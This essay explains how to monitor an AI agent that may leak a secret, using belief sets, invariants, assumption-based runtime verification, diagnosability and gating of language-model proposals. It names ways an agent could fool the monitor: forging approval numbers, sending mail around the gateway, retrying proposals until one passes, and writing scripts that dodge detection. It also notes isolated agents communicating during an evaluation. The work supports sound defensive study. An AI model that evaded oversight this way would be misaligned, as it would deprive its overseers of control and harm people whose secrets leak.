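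The vault rule removes (1,0,0) straight after the shell command. Either the agent has not read the secret or it has approval, so the message cannot be a violation, and the alarm at the second entry disappears. If the vault really enforces this rule, the invariant spares the company an alarm every time the agent searches the folder and then writes to a customer. The invariant also depends on the supervisor never revoking an approval. Otherwise it would hold when the vault opened but might be false by the time the agent sent the message.

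### What a false invariant costs

The table also shows what happens if the vault rule is false, for example because a fault lets the agent open the vault without approval. The agent then leaks the secret, and the actual state after the message is (1,0,1). The monitor raises no alarm because it has already discarded (1,0,0), the state that leads there. The only state that fits both the vault's log and the invariant is (1,1,0), so the monitor wrongly concludes that the agent had approval. The register contradicts this and empties the belief set. The monitor then reports a mistake in its model or records, and somebody still has to work out that the agent leaked the secret. If the company kept no register, the monitor would never report anything.

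The invariant about approval numbers can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the supervisor approved the message in the chat application, but the mail system forgot to add the number. The agent has done nothing wrong, and the actual state is (1,1,0). The monitor discards this state at the second entry and raises a false certain-violation alarm at the third. If the register then shows an approval, the set shrinks to (1,1,1), the state in which the approval came too late, so the false alarm stays on. The set never becomes empty, and the mistake can't be detected from the log, though it could be if the register recorded the time of each approval.

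A false invariant can make the monitor discard the actual state. If that state is unsafe, the possible-violation alarm can miss a violation, and if it is safe, the certain-violation alarm can sound when there is no violation.

Engineers can check the two halves of the approval-number invariant separately. The certain-violation alarm depends on the first half, "every approved message has a number", because it makes a missing number proof that there was no approval. The second half, "no other message has a number", allows the monitor to raise no alarm when a number is present. If the agent could type a plausible number into its own message, it could suppress the possible-violation alarm.

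### Assumption-based runtime verification

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta developed the most complete treatment of monitoring with this kind of knowledge, called assumption-based runtime verification. The monitor receives a rule φ and an assumption K about how the system behaves. K may be a detailed model or a simple constraint on a few variables. In one of their examples, K consists only of a coupling invariant, which requires exactly one of two statements, p and q, to be true at each step.

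In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, Tian (2022) calls the model an assumption because complex systems may behave differently from their models at runtime. A monitor therefore has to allow for the model being wrong.

The monitor's "out-of-model" verdict is the only one of its four that concerns K itself. It means no run of K fits the log, so the system has violated the assumption. In an earlier method by Leucker, the output was undefined if the system departed from its model. The new verdict covers that case, but only once the departure shows in the log. In the vault example, the invariant was false from the first entry, but the belief set became empty only at the fourth.

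Tian points out that writing the assumption into the rule, as "if K holds, then φ holds", and using an ordinary monitor gives weaker verdicts than an assumption-based monitor. Suppose φ fails on every run of K that fits the log. The assumption-based monitor reports a violation. The ordinary monitor may remain inconclusive, because its verdict must also hold for continuations in which the system later departs from K, and the conditional rule is true of those.

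#### The algorithm and its resets

The monitor combines K with an automaton for φ and with another for the negation of φ. These combinations give the two sets of states described earlier, one for runs that satisfy φ and one for runs that violate it.

An ordinary monitor of this type becomes useless after its first definite verdict, because later entries cannot change it. Restarting the monitor would erase what it has inferred about the system. A reset avoids this by taking the union of the two sets. Each set combines information about the past, the current position in the model and the truth of φ from the old starting point. The union merges both answers about φ, so it keeps only the information about the past and the current position. The monitor then moves one step forward and divides the states again by whether φ holds from the new entry onwards.

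Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta illustrate this with the rule "p never occurs" and the assumption "p occurs at most once". When p occurs, the verdict is "violated". After a reset, the verdict is "satisfied", because the monitor still has a record of the first p and the assumption rules out a second. If p occurs again, the verdict becomes "out-of-model" and stays there even after another reset, because the union of two empty sets is empty.

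This example also shows a risk if p stands for a leak. After the first leak and a reset, the monitor would predict no more leaks, so it would report a second leak as a broken assumption rather than a violation.

#### Why a stronger assumption gives earlier verdicts

Suppose K<sub>2</sub> allows only some of the runs that K<sub>1</sub> allows. Then every run of K<sub>2</sub> that fits a given log is also a run of K<sub>1</sub> that fits it. If φ fails on all the fitting runs of K<sub>1</sub>, it also fails on all those of K<sub>2</sub>, so the verdict remains "violated" unless no runs are left. If φ holds on some fitting runs of K<sub>1</sub> and fails on others, K<sub>2</sub> may exclude all the runs of one kind and turn "unknown" into a definite verdict. When K<sub>2</sub> is true, the actual run always remains, so the definite verdict is correct and comes at least as early as it would under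 K<sub>1</sub>.

Some rules can't be given a definite verdict without an assumption. *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) considers the rule that every request must be followed by an acknowledgement. No finite log can prove that this rule was kept or broken, because an acknowledgement may still come and another request may always follow. Suppose, however, that no acknowledgement will ever come if a second request arrives before the first is acknowledged. Two requests in a row then prove a violation.

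Henzinger and Saraç also show that a stronger assumption can leave the monitor unable to reach a verdict. Their rule requires that *a* never occurs and that, from some point on, only *c* occurs. Without an assumption, the monitor can report a violation as soon as it sees *a*. Under the assumption that *a* never occurs, only the second part is in doubt, and no finite log can settle it. This is consistent with the argument above, because the verdict for any log that is still possible is as definite as before, but the assumption has excluded the logs that would have led to a verdict.

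They add that a strong assumption that makes a rule monitorable is relatively easy to find, but that in practice one wants the weakest such assumption. An assumption may also only move the work from monitoring the rule to checking the assumption. They give a rule that needs k counters to monitor, but only k − ℓ under an assumption that takes ℓ counters to check.

#### What the experiments measured

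Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta built the method into NuRV, an extension of the model checker nuXmv, and tested it on 55 standard patterns for temporal rules. According to their conference slides, the patterns come from a survey of more than 500 specifications. They assumed that a condition s begins at most twice in a run. Under this assumption, eight patterns that an ordinary monitor could not settle became monitorable. One typical rule is that every p is eventually followed by s. Once s has begun and ended twice, any further p is a violation, because s cannot begin again.

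They then generated 500 random traces of 50 states each and compared monitors with and without the assumption. The assumption produced earlier verdicts on some traces for 15 of the 55 patterns, and on more than 50 traces for five of those. The slides give counts for only two of the five patterns, 372 of the 500 traces for one and 288 for the other. Running all the traces for a pattern took less than a second.

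The benefit depends heavily on the rule, since 40 patterns showed no earlier verdicts. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption may look artificial. They also generated every trace to satisfy it, so the experiment does not test the harm a false assumption could do. The factory example is more realistic, but they found its trace by using a model checker to search for a run in which the assumption led to an earlier verdict, so it shows that early detection is possible but not how common it would be.

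Tian also compared NuRV's speed with that of RV-Monitor, another program that generates monitors from rules. NuRV generated monitors for all 55 patterns in 0.467 seconds, while RV-Monitor took 78.6 seconds to generate 37. On a trace of ten million states, NuRV's monitors took about 0.25 seconds for each of those 37 patterns, and RV-Monitor's took between 0.5 and more than 6 seconds. These tests measured ordinary monitoring speed and provide little evidence about hidden variables.

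Assumptions can nevertheless make monitoring require a lot of computation. Tian proves that the general problem is as hard as model checking. Before the first entry, the monitor has to decide whether every run of K satisfies φ, which is itself model checking. For finite models, NuRV does the hardest part of this computation while building the monitor, before the system starts.

### Later extensions

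The 2019 method handles variables with a finite number of values. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) extends it to numbers such as temperatures. In the paper's example, a heater warms a tank of water, and the monitor observes the temperature and the command to switch the heater on, but not whether the heater is working. In the model, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on and falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step while it is off, staying between 0 and 100. A fault switches the heater off permanently.

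The rule requires the water to eventually reach 100 degrees after every command to switch on. In one log, the command comes at 0 degrees, then the temperature rises to 20 and falls to 10. An ordinary monitor cannot reach a verdict, because the water might still warm up. Under the model, the fall implies a permanent fault, so a monitor that uses the model reports a violation. A stricter rule allows only seven steps. If the water is still below 40 degrees after four steps, it cannot reach 100 in the remaining three, so the monitor can report the violation three steps before the deadline.

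This extra power requires more time and memory, because the formulas that describe the belief set can grow without limit and the monitor has to call general-purpose solvers. In Tian's tests, the fastest version took about 0.9 seconds to check two rules about the heater on a log of three entries. The method would be too slow for a system that produces many entries per second unless the checks became much faster.

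*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* handles numerical data differently, representing unknown inputs as symbols and using assumptions to restrict their values. For Boolean values and linear algebra, its monitor can discard old formulas to keep memory constant without losing any conclusions that the full history would support. The researchers tried the method on car-emissions tests and heart-rate monitoring. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues extended assumption-based monitoring to rules with real-time deadlines. A classical monitor judges a rule only from the start of the trace. Resets solve this problem, and *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*, by Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues, also addresses it.

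Once a violation is certain, an operator may want to know which hidden fault caused it. *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations*, by Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, uses a model to identify the fault. In one example, a room has three ordinary lights and an emergency light that must always be on. The monitor cannot observe the emergency light, but the room is dark only if every light is off, so darkness proves that the emergency light has failed. If the room is lit, the monitor cannot determine whether the emergency light works. The method also leaves out real faults that are irrelevant to the violation. If a rule requires the first two lights to be on, and the first and third have failed, the method reports only the first light's failure.

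### Which invariants a monitor can rely on

An invariant is most reliable when the system's architecture enforces it. If a mail gateway checks the supervisor's register before it adds a number, and all mail has to pass through the gateway, the monitor can use the approval-number invariant for both alarms. Engineers still have to check every route, because an agent that can run shell commands may be able to open its own network connection and send mail that bypasses the gateway. Enforcement can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when supposedly isolated AI agents communicated with one another during a security evaluation.

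A proof can establish an invariant for every run of a program, including runs that nobody has tested. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta contrast their assumptions, which a system can violate, with an earlier method that predicts upcoming events with certainty by analysing the monitored program's code. But a proof about an algorithm does not cover mistakes in the code, the compiler or the hardware, which Tian lists as ways in which verified software can still fail. An old version of the logic solver MiniSat, for example, gave wrong answers on machines that treated a type of number as unsigned when the programmer had expected it to be signed. Engineers can prove invariants about the gateway or the vault more easily than about the AI agent's choices, since the agent may rewrite its plans during the run.

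Designers and operators can also state invariants from their knowledge of the system. Tian names design models and conversations with operators as sources, and Henzinger and Saraç add knowledge about the environment and the results of other monitors. These invariants justify an alarm only as far as someone keeps them up to date. In Stouls and Potet's network, a configuration file may list only James and Alice as users of a computer. If a third person starts using it, the monitor may pass a message that the policy forbids.

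Assumption-based monitoring can test a stated invariant. If the rule φ is always true, the only possible verdicts are "satisfied" and "out-of-model", so the monitor checks only whether the system follows K. A company could run such a monitor for some weeks before using K to suppress alarms. If the verdict were never "out-of-model", the log would not have contradicted K, although K might still have been false in ways the log did not record.

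Invariants learned from past runs have the weakest basis. If a pattern held in all of 300 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. This figure applies only if future runs resemble the past ones, which may not be true after the company changes the agent's model, tools or tasks. A learned invariant can help engineers decide what to investigate or enforce, but it cannot guarantee that every alarm is correct or that every violation raises an alarm.

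An invariant that the agent can break should not suppress an alarm, however often it has held. Suppose the vault opens to anyone, but the agent's instructions tell it to open the vault only after approval. The instructions give the same condition as the vault rule, that r is 1 only if a is 1. But the condition now holds only if the agent follows its instructions, and the company runs the monitor because the agent may not. A monitor that used this invariant would miss the leak if the agent disobeyed.

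The company can still use a doubtful invariant by keeping two belief sets, a narrower one with the invariant and a wider one without it, and basing both alarms on the wider set. In the running example, the message then sets off the possible-violation alarm, while the narrower set contains only safe states. Whoever receives the alarm can see that a leak would require the agent to have opened the vault without approval. When the register shows no approval, the narrower set becomes empty and the wider one contains only (1,0,1). If the model and the records are correct, the company then knows that the agent opened the vault against its instructions and leaked the secret.

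## What a monitor cannot determine from its observations

In the running example, the register's fourth and final entry showed no approval, so the monitor could report a certain violation. If that entry had shown an approval, two states would have fit it, (1,1,1) and (1,1,0). The belief set after the third entry was (1,0,1), (1,1,1) and (1,1,0), and an approval by the supervisor since then would turn (1,0,1) into (1,1,1). The agent broke the rule in (1,1,1), where the approval came after the message, but not in (1,1,0), where it came before.

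No later log entry can distinguish these two states. In both, the agent has read the secret and has approval, and neither fact can change later. The agent can therefore take the same steps from either state and leave the same entries. The possible-violation alarm stays on for the rest of the run, and the certain-violation alarm never turns on. No other monitor can do better with the same model and log. Engineers can find out before the system runs whether this can happen.

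### Diagnosability

The question comes from work on faults in machines. Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018), in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*, recount that in the early 1990s Ford and Johnson Controls wanted to detect failures in equipment with few sensors. One early model was of a heating system with a controller, a valve, a pump, a boiler, a fan and a heating coil, but only two sensors, one for flow and one for pump pressure. A stuck valve had to be inferred from those two readings.

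Meera Sampath and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the resulting theory in 1995. Their diagnoser keeps the set of possible states and gives each state a label, v in the running example, that records whether the fault has occurred. The estimate is normal if no state in the set is labeled as having the fault, faulty if all of them are, and uncertain if only some are. An uncertain estimate sets off only the possible-violation alarm, and a faulty estimate sets off both alarms.

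A fault is diagnosable if the diagnoser can always detect it with certainty within a bounded number of steps. More exactly, there must be a single number n that works for every run. If the fault has occurred in a run s, and t is any continuation of s with at least n steps, then every run of the model that produces the same observations as s followed by t must also contain the fault.

A single run that stays uncertain forever is enough to break this condition. The violation in the running example is therefore not diagnosable, even though the monitor became certain of it when the register showed no approval. The opposite extreme is opacity, where an observer can never be certain that an event has occurred. Opacity can be desirable, as in Bollig's example of a system that shows general activity but hides whether someone opened a confidential file. If violations are opaque to a monitor, it will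 never raise its certain-violation alarm.

The 1995 definition of diagnosability assumes that the system never stops, but an agent's task ends. If the agent leaks the secret in its last step, the run doesn't continue for n more steps, so the definition doesn't require the leak to be detected. The leak can therefore go undetected in a system that counts as diagnosable. Engineers can avoid this by adding to the model an idle step that a finished system repeats forever.

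### Testing with two copies of the model

Sampath and colleagues tested for diagnosability by building the diagnoser and examining its cycles, which can take exponential time. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2001) gave a polynomial-time test in *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems*, and according to Lafortune and colleagues, another group found one independently at about the same time. This approach searches directly for a counterexample, which is a faulty run and a fault-free run that produce the same observations forever.

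The test runs two copies of the model side by side. Either copy may take an unseen step alone, but if one takes a step that leaves an entry, the other must take a step that leaves the same entry. Only the first copy may contain the fault. Because the model is finite, two runs can continue together forever only if some pair of states repeats. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) states that the fault is not diagnosable if and only if the test can reach a cycle in which the first copy has the fault, the second does not, and the first copy takes at least one step. The last condition excludes cycles in which the second copy takes unseen steps while the first stands still, because they do not show that the fault stays hidden as the faulty run continues.

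In the running example, both copies run the shell command and read the secret. In the first copy, the agent sends the message and then the supervisor approves, which leads to (1,1,1). In the second, the approval comes first, which leads to (1,1,0). Each copy has logged a shell command and a message. Both can now produce a register entry showing an approval without changing state, which completes the cycle.

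A model with n states has at most n² pairs. The running example has 64 pairs, and a model with twenty yes-or-no facts has about a trillion, which is still far fewer than the number of possible belief sets. The first polynomial-time tests relied on several assumptions about the model. *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) describes a test that needs none of them.

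The test is harder for Petri nets, which represent a system as tokens moving between places and suit systems with many processes running at once. According to *The Complexity of Diagnosability and Opacity Verification for Petri Nets*, the problem is PSPACE-complete if no place can hold more than one token and EXPSPACE-complete for general Petri nets, where the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the net. A team that models a changing number of agents with shared files could run into this difficulty.

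### Certainty soon, eventually or never

Bollig uses four small systems to show how long a monitor may have to wait. The monitor can see p and r but not the error. In all four systems, a run without an error shows p forever.

| System | What the log shows from the error onwards | When the monitor is certain of the error |
|---|---|---|
| S<sub>1</sub> | p twice, then r forever | Two steps after the error |
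| S<sub>2</sub> | p forever | Never |
| S<sub>3</sub> | An empty observation, then p forever | Immediately |
| S<sub>4</sub> | p any finite number of times, then r forever | Eventually, but with no fixed limit |

For example, r might be a company auditor's report of a leak. In S<sub>1</sub>, the auditor always reports a leak two steps later. In S<sub>4</sub>, the auditor eventually reports every leak, but may take any amount of time. In S<sub>2</sub>, there is no auditor.

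If the log records empty steps, the monitor can detect the error in S<sub>3</sub> from the empty observation. Otherwise, S<sub>3</sub> produces the same log as S<sub>2</sub>, and the monitor cannot detect the error.

S<sub>4</sub> assumes that the auditor will not wait forever. An ordinary finite-state model cannot express this, because if it always lets the auditor wait one more step, it also contains a run in which the auditor never reports. That run looks the same as one without a leak. Bollig uses Büchi automata, which accept an infinite run only if it passes through certain states infinitely often, so they can exclude the endless wait. Without such a condition, a monitor that is guaranteed to reach certainty eventually in a finite-state system will do so within a fixed number of steps. Yoo and Garcia, in *Event Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Uniformly and Nonuniformly Bounded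 Diagnosis Delays*, study delays that are always finite but have no common bound, and give a polynomial-time test for one version of the problem.

For a company, S<sub>4</sub> may be little better than S<sub>2</sub>, because no log can disprove the promise that a report will come. The report may always come later. A deadline for the auditor would turn S<sub>4</sub> into a system like S<sub>1</sub>, where certainty comes within a fixed number of steps. But the monitor would have to rely on the auditor to meet the deadline, because an unreported leak leaves the same log as a run without a leak. If the auditor had to file a report at fixed times, whether or not a leak had occurred, the log would show when a report was missing.

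Bollig proves that a monitor can detect every error within D steps if and only if, in every error-free run, it can always rule out errors from D or more steps earlier. Otherwise, some faulty run would produce the same observations as an error-free run for at least D steps after its error, so the monitor could not detect that error within D steps.

This equivalence can fail when several monitors read separate logs. In one of Bollig's examples, an error always leaves a trace one step later, but the trace may appear in either of two logs. One of the two monitors therefore detects every error. But a monitor whose log contains no trace cannot rule out an old error, because the trace may be in the other log. A single monitor that reads both logs can rule it out if neither contains a trace. The same would apply to a company that checks its mail log and its vault log separately.

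### When the observations are enough

Diagnosability allows the monitor some time. Ferrando gives the condition for a monitor that must answer correctly after every event. Let H be the set of histories that can occur in the deployment, let b(τ) be the correct answer after history τ, and let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives. An exact monitor exists if and only if, for all τ and τ′ in H,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′).

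The proof has two parts. If two histories produce the same observations but require different answers, the monitor must be wrong about one of them. If this never happens, the monitor can give each observation the answer that is correct for every history that produces it. Ferrando assumes that the events reach each monitor in one preserved order and that the software recording them works correctly. The condition also depends on H, because omitting from H a history that can occur may make the observations look sufficient when they are not.

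For the question of whether the agent has broken the rule, the condition means that the belief set never contains both safe and unsafe states. S<sub>3</sub> passes this test. S<sub>1</sub> fails it, even though the error is diagnosable, because the log still looks normal just after the error.

A monitor can meet the condition without observing everything. Ferrando notes that a monitor that checks approvals can use a trusted yes-or-no value instead of the supervisor's credentials, as long as the value is tied to the right incident. But removing entries that look irrelevant can be harmful. If a rule requires an approval within the last six entries, and a filter drops the diagnostic entries that came after an old approval, that approval can appear recent enough.

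A theorem about groups of agents is a special case of this condition. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents a collaboration with a cooperation graph. Its nodes are actions and their products, such as messages, code patches and test reports, and its arrows show the dependencies between them. A second graph lists the remaining work and who is responsible for it, and a map connects the two graphs through evidence. The work is "sound" if every claim about it that could affect a later decision can be traced to recorded events and valid evidence.

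The theorem concerns a monitor that observes only the shape of the cooperation graph, without labels. If two possible states have graphs of the same shape but the work is sound in only one of them, the monitor cannot flag every unsound state without also flagging some sound ones. For example, a testing agent may read a patch and write a report, and another agent may then release the patch. The graph can have the same shape whether the patch passed or failed. The same limit applies to checking whether each task has gone to a suitable agent. Zhang and colleagues define an agent as suitable if no other available agent is better for the task by more than a set margin.

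The theorem gives reason for caution about tools that record which agents exchanged messages but not what the messages established. Cooperation graphs could still be useful for monitoring, because a label with the test result could be enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Approving actions when two states look alike

A gate that approves actions before they happen has a similar problem, though it may have statistical evidence that favours one state over another. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much such evidence can help when an untrusted program, such as a language model, proposes the actions. An action is viable in a state if it keeps to the rules and leaves a safe fallback available.

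Suppose an action is viable in state x but not in state x′. For example, the agent has read the secret in both, but has approval to send a message only in x. The theorem uses three quantities:

- α is an upper limit on the probability that the gate, in state x′, allows any action that is not viable there.
- 1 − β is a lower limit on the probability that it allows this particular action in state x.
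- δ is the total-variation distance between what the gate observes in the two states, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event.

The theorem states that α + β + δ ≥ 1. In state x, the gate allows the action with probability at least 1 − β. Its observations in x′ can reduce this probability by at most δ, so it still allows the action there with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Allowing the action in x′ is an error, so α must be at least 1 − β − δ.

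If the two states produce identical observations, δ is 0, and a gate that allows 95% of approved messages also allows at least 95% of unapproved ones. If δ is 0.5, the gate still allows at least 45% of unapproved messages. The proof assumes that the state stays fixed during the decision and that the gate follows a fixed, possibly randomized policy for gathering evidence and deciding, but not any particular type of noise. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the case δ = 0 is a statistical version of a condition long known in control theory, that a controller cannot be required to act differently after histories it cannot distinguish. They add the trade-off for states that observations can partly distinguish.

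### Limits of computation

The limits described so far come from missing information, but even a monitor that can read all of an agent's code cannot answer some questions. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper must base each decision on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

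A program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the secret file if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, states that no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so certifying the program as safe would prove the conjecture. More generally, a program can carry out any computation and open the file when the computation halts. A method that certified every safe program of this kind would identify every computation that never halts. Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no method can do this.

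The gatekeeper can still confirm every violation of a prohibition by running the program until the violation occurs. Pérez-Acle proves that, for two other kinds of rule, no method can confirm all violations or all cases of compliance. The first kind requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives, and the second requires the program to eventually answer every request.

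These results assume a general-purpose programming language with no limit on time or memory. With a limit of T steps, every such question becomes decidable, but any checker that is always correct must run for almost T steps on at least one program. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the checker, not typical ones. A company may still face such programs if its agent writes its own scripts and might be trying to avoid detection.

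The same problem affects the belief set, because to update it exactly, the monitor must find every state that the system could reach through unseen steps. If the agent has left a script running in the background, the monitor may have to determine whether the script could ever open the secret file. It could always do this for the eight states of the running example by trying every path, but for an arbitrary script it may never be able to rule out that the file could be opened.

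The monitor can therefore compute exact sets only for a finite model or for certain infinite models with enough structure. Otherwise it has to keep a larger set that covers everything the script might do, including reading the secret. Both alarms remain reliable with any larger set, but they become less precise.

### What engineers can change

The most direct remedy is to log another variable. The test with two copies finds a pair of runs that shows which fact is missing. In the running example, the missing fact is whether approval came before the message, so the mail gateway could write the current approval status into each message's entry. A second test would then find a different pair, in which the agent sends a message without approval in both runs but has read the secret in only one. To exclude this pair too, the vault would have to log every read, with its time, within a fixed number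 of entries. The monitor could then identify every violation within that limit.

A monitor can also probe the system, but what it can learn depends on when it does so. If it checks the register immediately after the message and finds no approval, only (0,0,0) and (1,0,1) remain possible. The vault's confirmation that the agent read the secret is then enough to raise the certain-violation alarm, even if the supervisor approves later. If the monitor first checks after the supervisor has approved, it cannot distinguish (1,1,1) from (1,1,0), however often it repeats the check. Wan and colleagues prove more generally that if two states give the same observations under every possible way of probing, no number of probes will allow a gate to be both reliable and useful.

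Another option is to restrict what the system can do. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) proposes designing a system's controller and diagnoser together, because a controller designed separately can make faults harder to diagnose. The company could set the register to reject approvals for messages the agent has already sent. The state (1,1,1) would then be impossible, and an approval in the register would prove that the agent had obeyed the rule.

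Restricting the agent's scripts can also avoid the limits of computation. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It may reject anything else without classifying it. If the company needs only a few kinds of script, engineers can check which files those scripts open and let the agent run only those. The agent loses some flexibility, but the monitor no longer has to account for what an unfamiliar script might have done.

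If the uncertainty remains, a gate can allow only actions that are safe in every state of the belief set. Wan and colleagues write this as

A<sub>common</sub>(C) = ⋂<sub>x ∈ C</sub> A<sub>viable</sub>(x),

where C is the set of states that the gate cannot exclude and A<sub>viable</sub>(x) is the set of viable actions in state x. After the shell command in the running example, C contains (1,0,0), in which an outside message would break the rule. The gate therefore holds the message, but the agent can continue with work inside the company. In the other three states the message would have been harmless, so the gate will sometimes hold up legitimate mail. More information makes C smaller and can only increase the number of actions the gate allows. If no proposed action is safe in every state, the system has to switch to its fallback.

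Wan and colleagues also warn against testing each proposed action separately and accepting a small error rate for each test, because a language model can keep proposing actions until one passes. If all the proposals are unsafe and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. The gate should instead limit the probability that the set of allowed actions contains an unsafe one.

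A gate protects only the channels it controls, even if its rule for choosing actions is perfect. Ferrando's proof that a gate prevents violations requires every effect to pass through the gate. The gate must also block an action whenever its check rejects the action or fails to run properly, and it must handle decisions and their effects one at a time. Otherwise, one agent could get permission to read the secret while another gets permission to send a message, and these actions could break the rule together even though each is safe alone.

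## Which alarm should trigger which response

A gate that holds every doubtful message will sometimes delay legitimate mail, but a company may accept that because a short delay does little harm. Terminating the agent does more harm because it can destroy a day's work. A more harmful response therefore needs stronger evidence of a violation, and the two alarms suit different responses.

### The probability that justifies acting

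Let p be the probability that the agent has broken the rule, given the log. Let C<sub>F</sub> be the cost of acting when there was no violation, and C<sub>M</sub> the cost of failing to act when there was one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C<sub>F</sub>, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pC<sub>M</sub>. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C<sub>F</sub> / (C<sub>F</sub> + C<sub>M</sub>).

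Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, derive it from four costs, one for each combination of treating or not treating a patient who is or is not ill. C<sub>M</sub> is the extra cost of leaving an ill patient untreated, and C<sub>F</sub> is the extra cost of treating a patient who is not ill. Because these costs are often hard to state in numbers, Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from p, the probability that the patient is ill. Treatment is then justified if C<sub>M</sub> is more than (1 − p)/p times C<sub>F</sub>.

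The rule can favour acting on the less likely possibility. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. For a monitor, this means C<sub>M</sub> should include only harm that the response can still prevent. In the running example, the message has already left when the alarm sounds, so a pause can prevent further leaks but not the first one.

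If every state in the belief set has a probability above zero, the possible-violation alarm is on exactly when p is above 0, and the certain-violation alarm is on exactly when p is 1. Acting on every possible-violation alarm therefore makes sense when C<sub>F</sub> is far smaller than C<sub>M</sub>, and waiting for the certain-violation alarm makes sense when C<sub>F</sub> is far larger than C<sub>M</sub>. Most responses fall between these extremes.

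### The running example with costs

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shell command read the secret and an independent 60% chance that the supervisor approved disclosure before the agent sent the message. After the message, the probability of a violation, p, is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. Once the vault's log confirms the read, p rises to 40%.

Suppose also that failing to respond to a violation causes a loss of 50 units, a needless pause a loss of 1 and a needless termination a loss of 20. A pause is then justified when the probability of a violation is above 1/51, or about 2%, and termination when it is above 20/70, or about 29%. The company should pause the agent after the message. If it then has to choose between terminating the agent and letting it resume, it should terminate after the vault's log arrives, even though the certain-violation alarm is still off. At a 40% probability of a violation,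 the expected loss is 12 units from terminating and 20 from resuming.

A company that cannot put a price on a leak can use Nixon and colleagues' version, which compares how bad the two possible errors are. If the probability of a violation is 4%, a pause is justified when missing a violation is more than 24 times as bad as pausing needlessly. At 40%, termination is justified when missing a violation is more than 1.5 times as bad as terminating needlessly.

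In 1,000 such runs, the possible-violation alarm sounds every time, for 40 violations. More information removes many of the false alarms:

| Information available to the monitor | Runs with an alarm | Violations | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command and message only | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Approval numbers on messages | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Vault log | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Approval numbers and vault log | 40 | 40 | 100% |

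Pausing the agent in all 1,000 runs costs 960 units in needless pauses, while ignoring every alarm costs 2,000. The company should therefore pause the agent even though 96% of the alarms are false. If the approval-number invariant holds, needless pauses cost only 360 units. With both sources of information, every remaining alarm signals a certain violation.

### Getting more information first

The company can also look for a missing record before it decides. Doctors have a similar option when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a study of general practitioners, describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and starts treatment without testing above the upper one.

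Suppose the register of approvals records when each approval was given and costs 1 unit to check. Once the vault has confirmed the read, the register would show whether the agent broke the rule. Checking any record that settles this for 1 unit is better than letting the agent resume if 50p is more than 1, and better than terminating it immediately if 20(1 − p) is more than 1. The company should therefore check such a record whenever p is between 2% and 95%. At 40%, checking the register costs 1 unit, while terminating the agent immediately has an expected cost of 12.

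This calculation assumes that waiting is harmless. If an agent that has broken the rule could do w units of further harm during the check, checking has an expected loss of 1 + pw. When p is 40%, immediate termination is better if w is above 27.5. Pausing the agent during the check keeps w small, so a sensible order is to pause, fetch the record and then decide. Some monitors can request the missing information themselves.

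### Which responses suit each alarm

A possible violation is enough reason to fetch a record, hold an irreversible action, or ask a person. These responses do little harm if the agent turns out to have obeyed the rule. Terminating the agent, permanently revoking its access, or blaming someone for a leak should usually wait for the certain-violation alarm.

Blame has an especially high threshold because delaying it does little harm. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as delaying a true one, the threshold is 99%. Even the certain-violation alarm may not meet this threshold, because its guarantee depends on the model. If there is a 2% chance that the invariant behind an alarm is false, and the alarm would then be wrong, p is only 98%. Someone should check the invariant and the records before accusing anybody.

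The best response also depends on how easily people can reverse it. Revoking a password for ten minutes is closer to pausing the agent than to terminating it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules then block the dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest.

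Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar range of responses, although its checks come from a classifier, not a belief set. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), when an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

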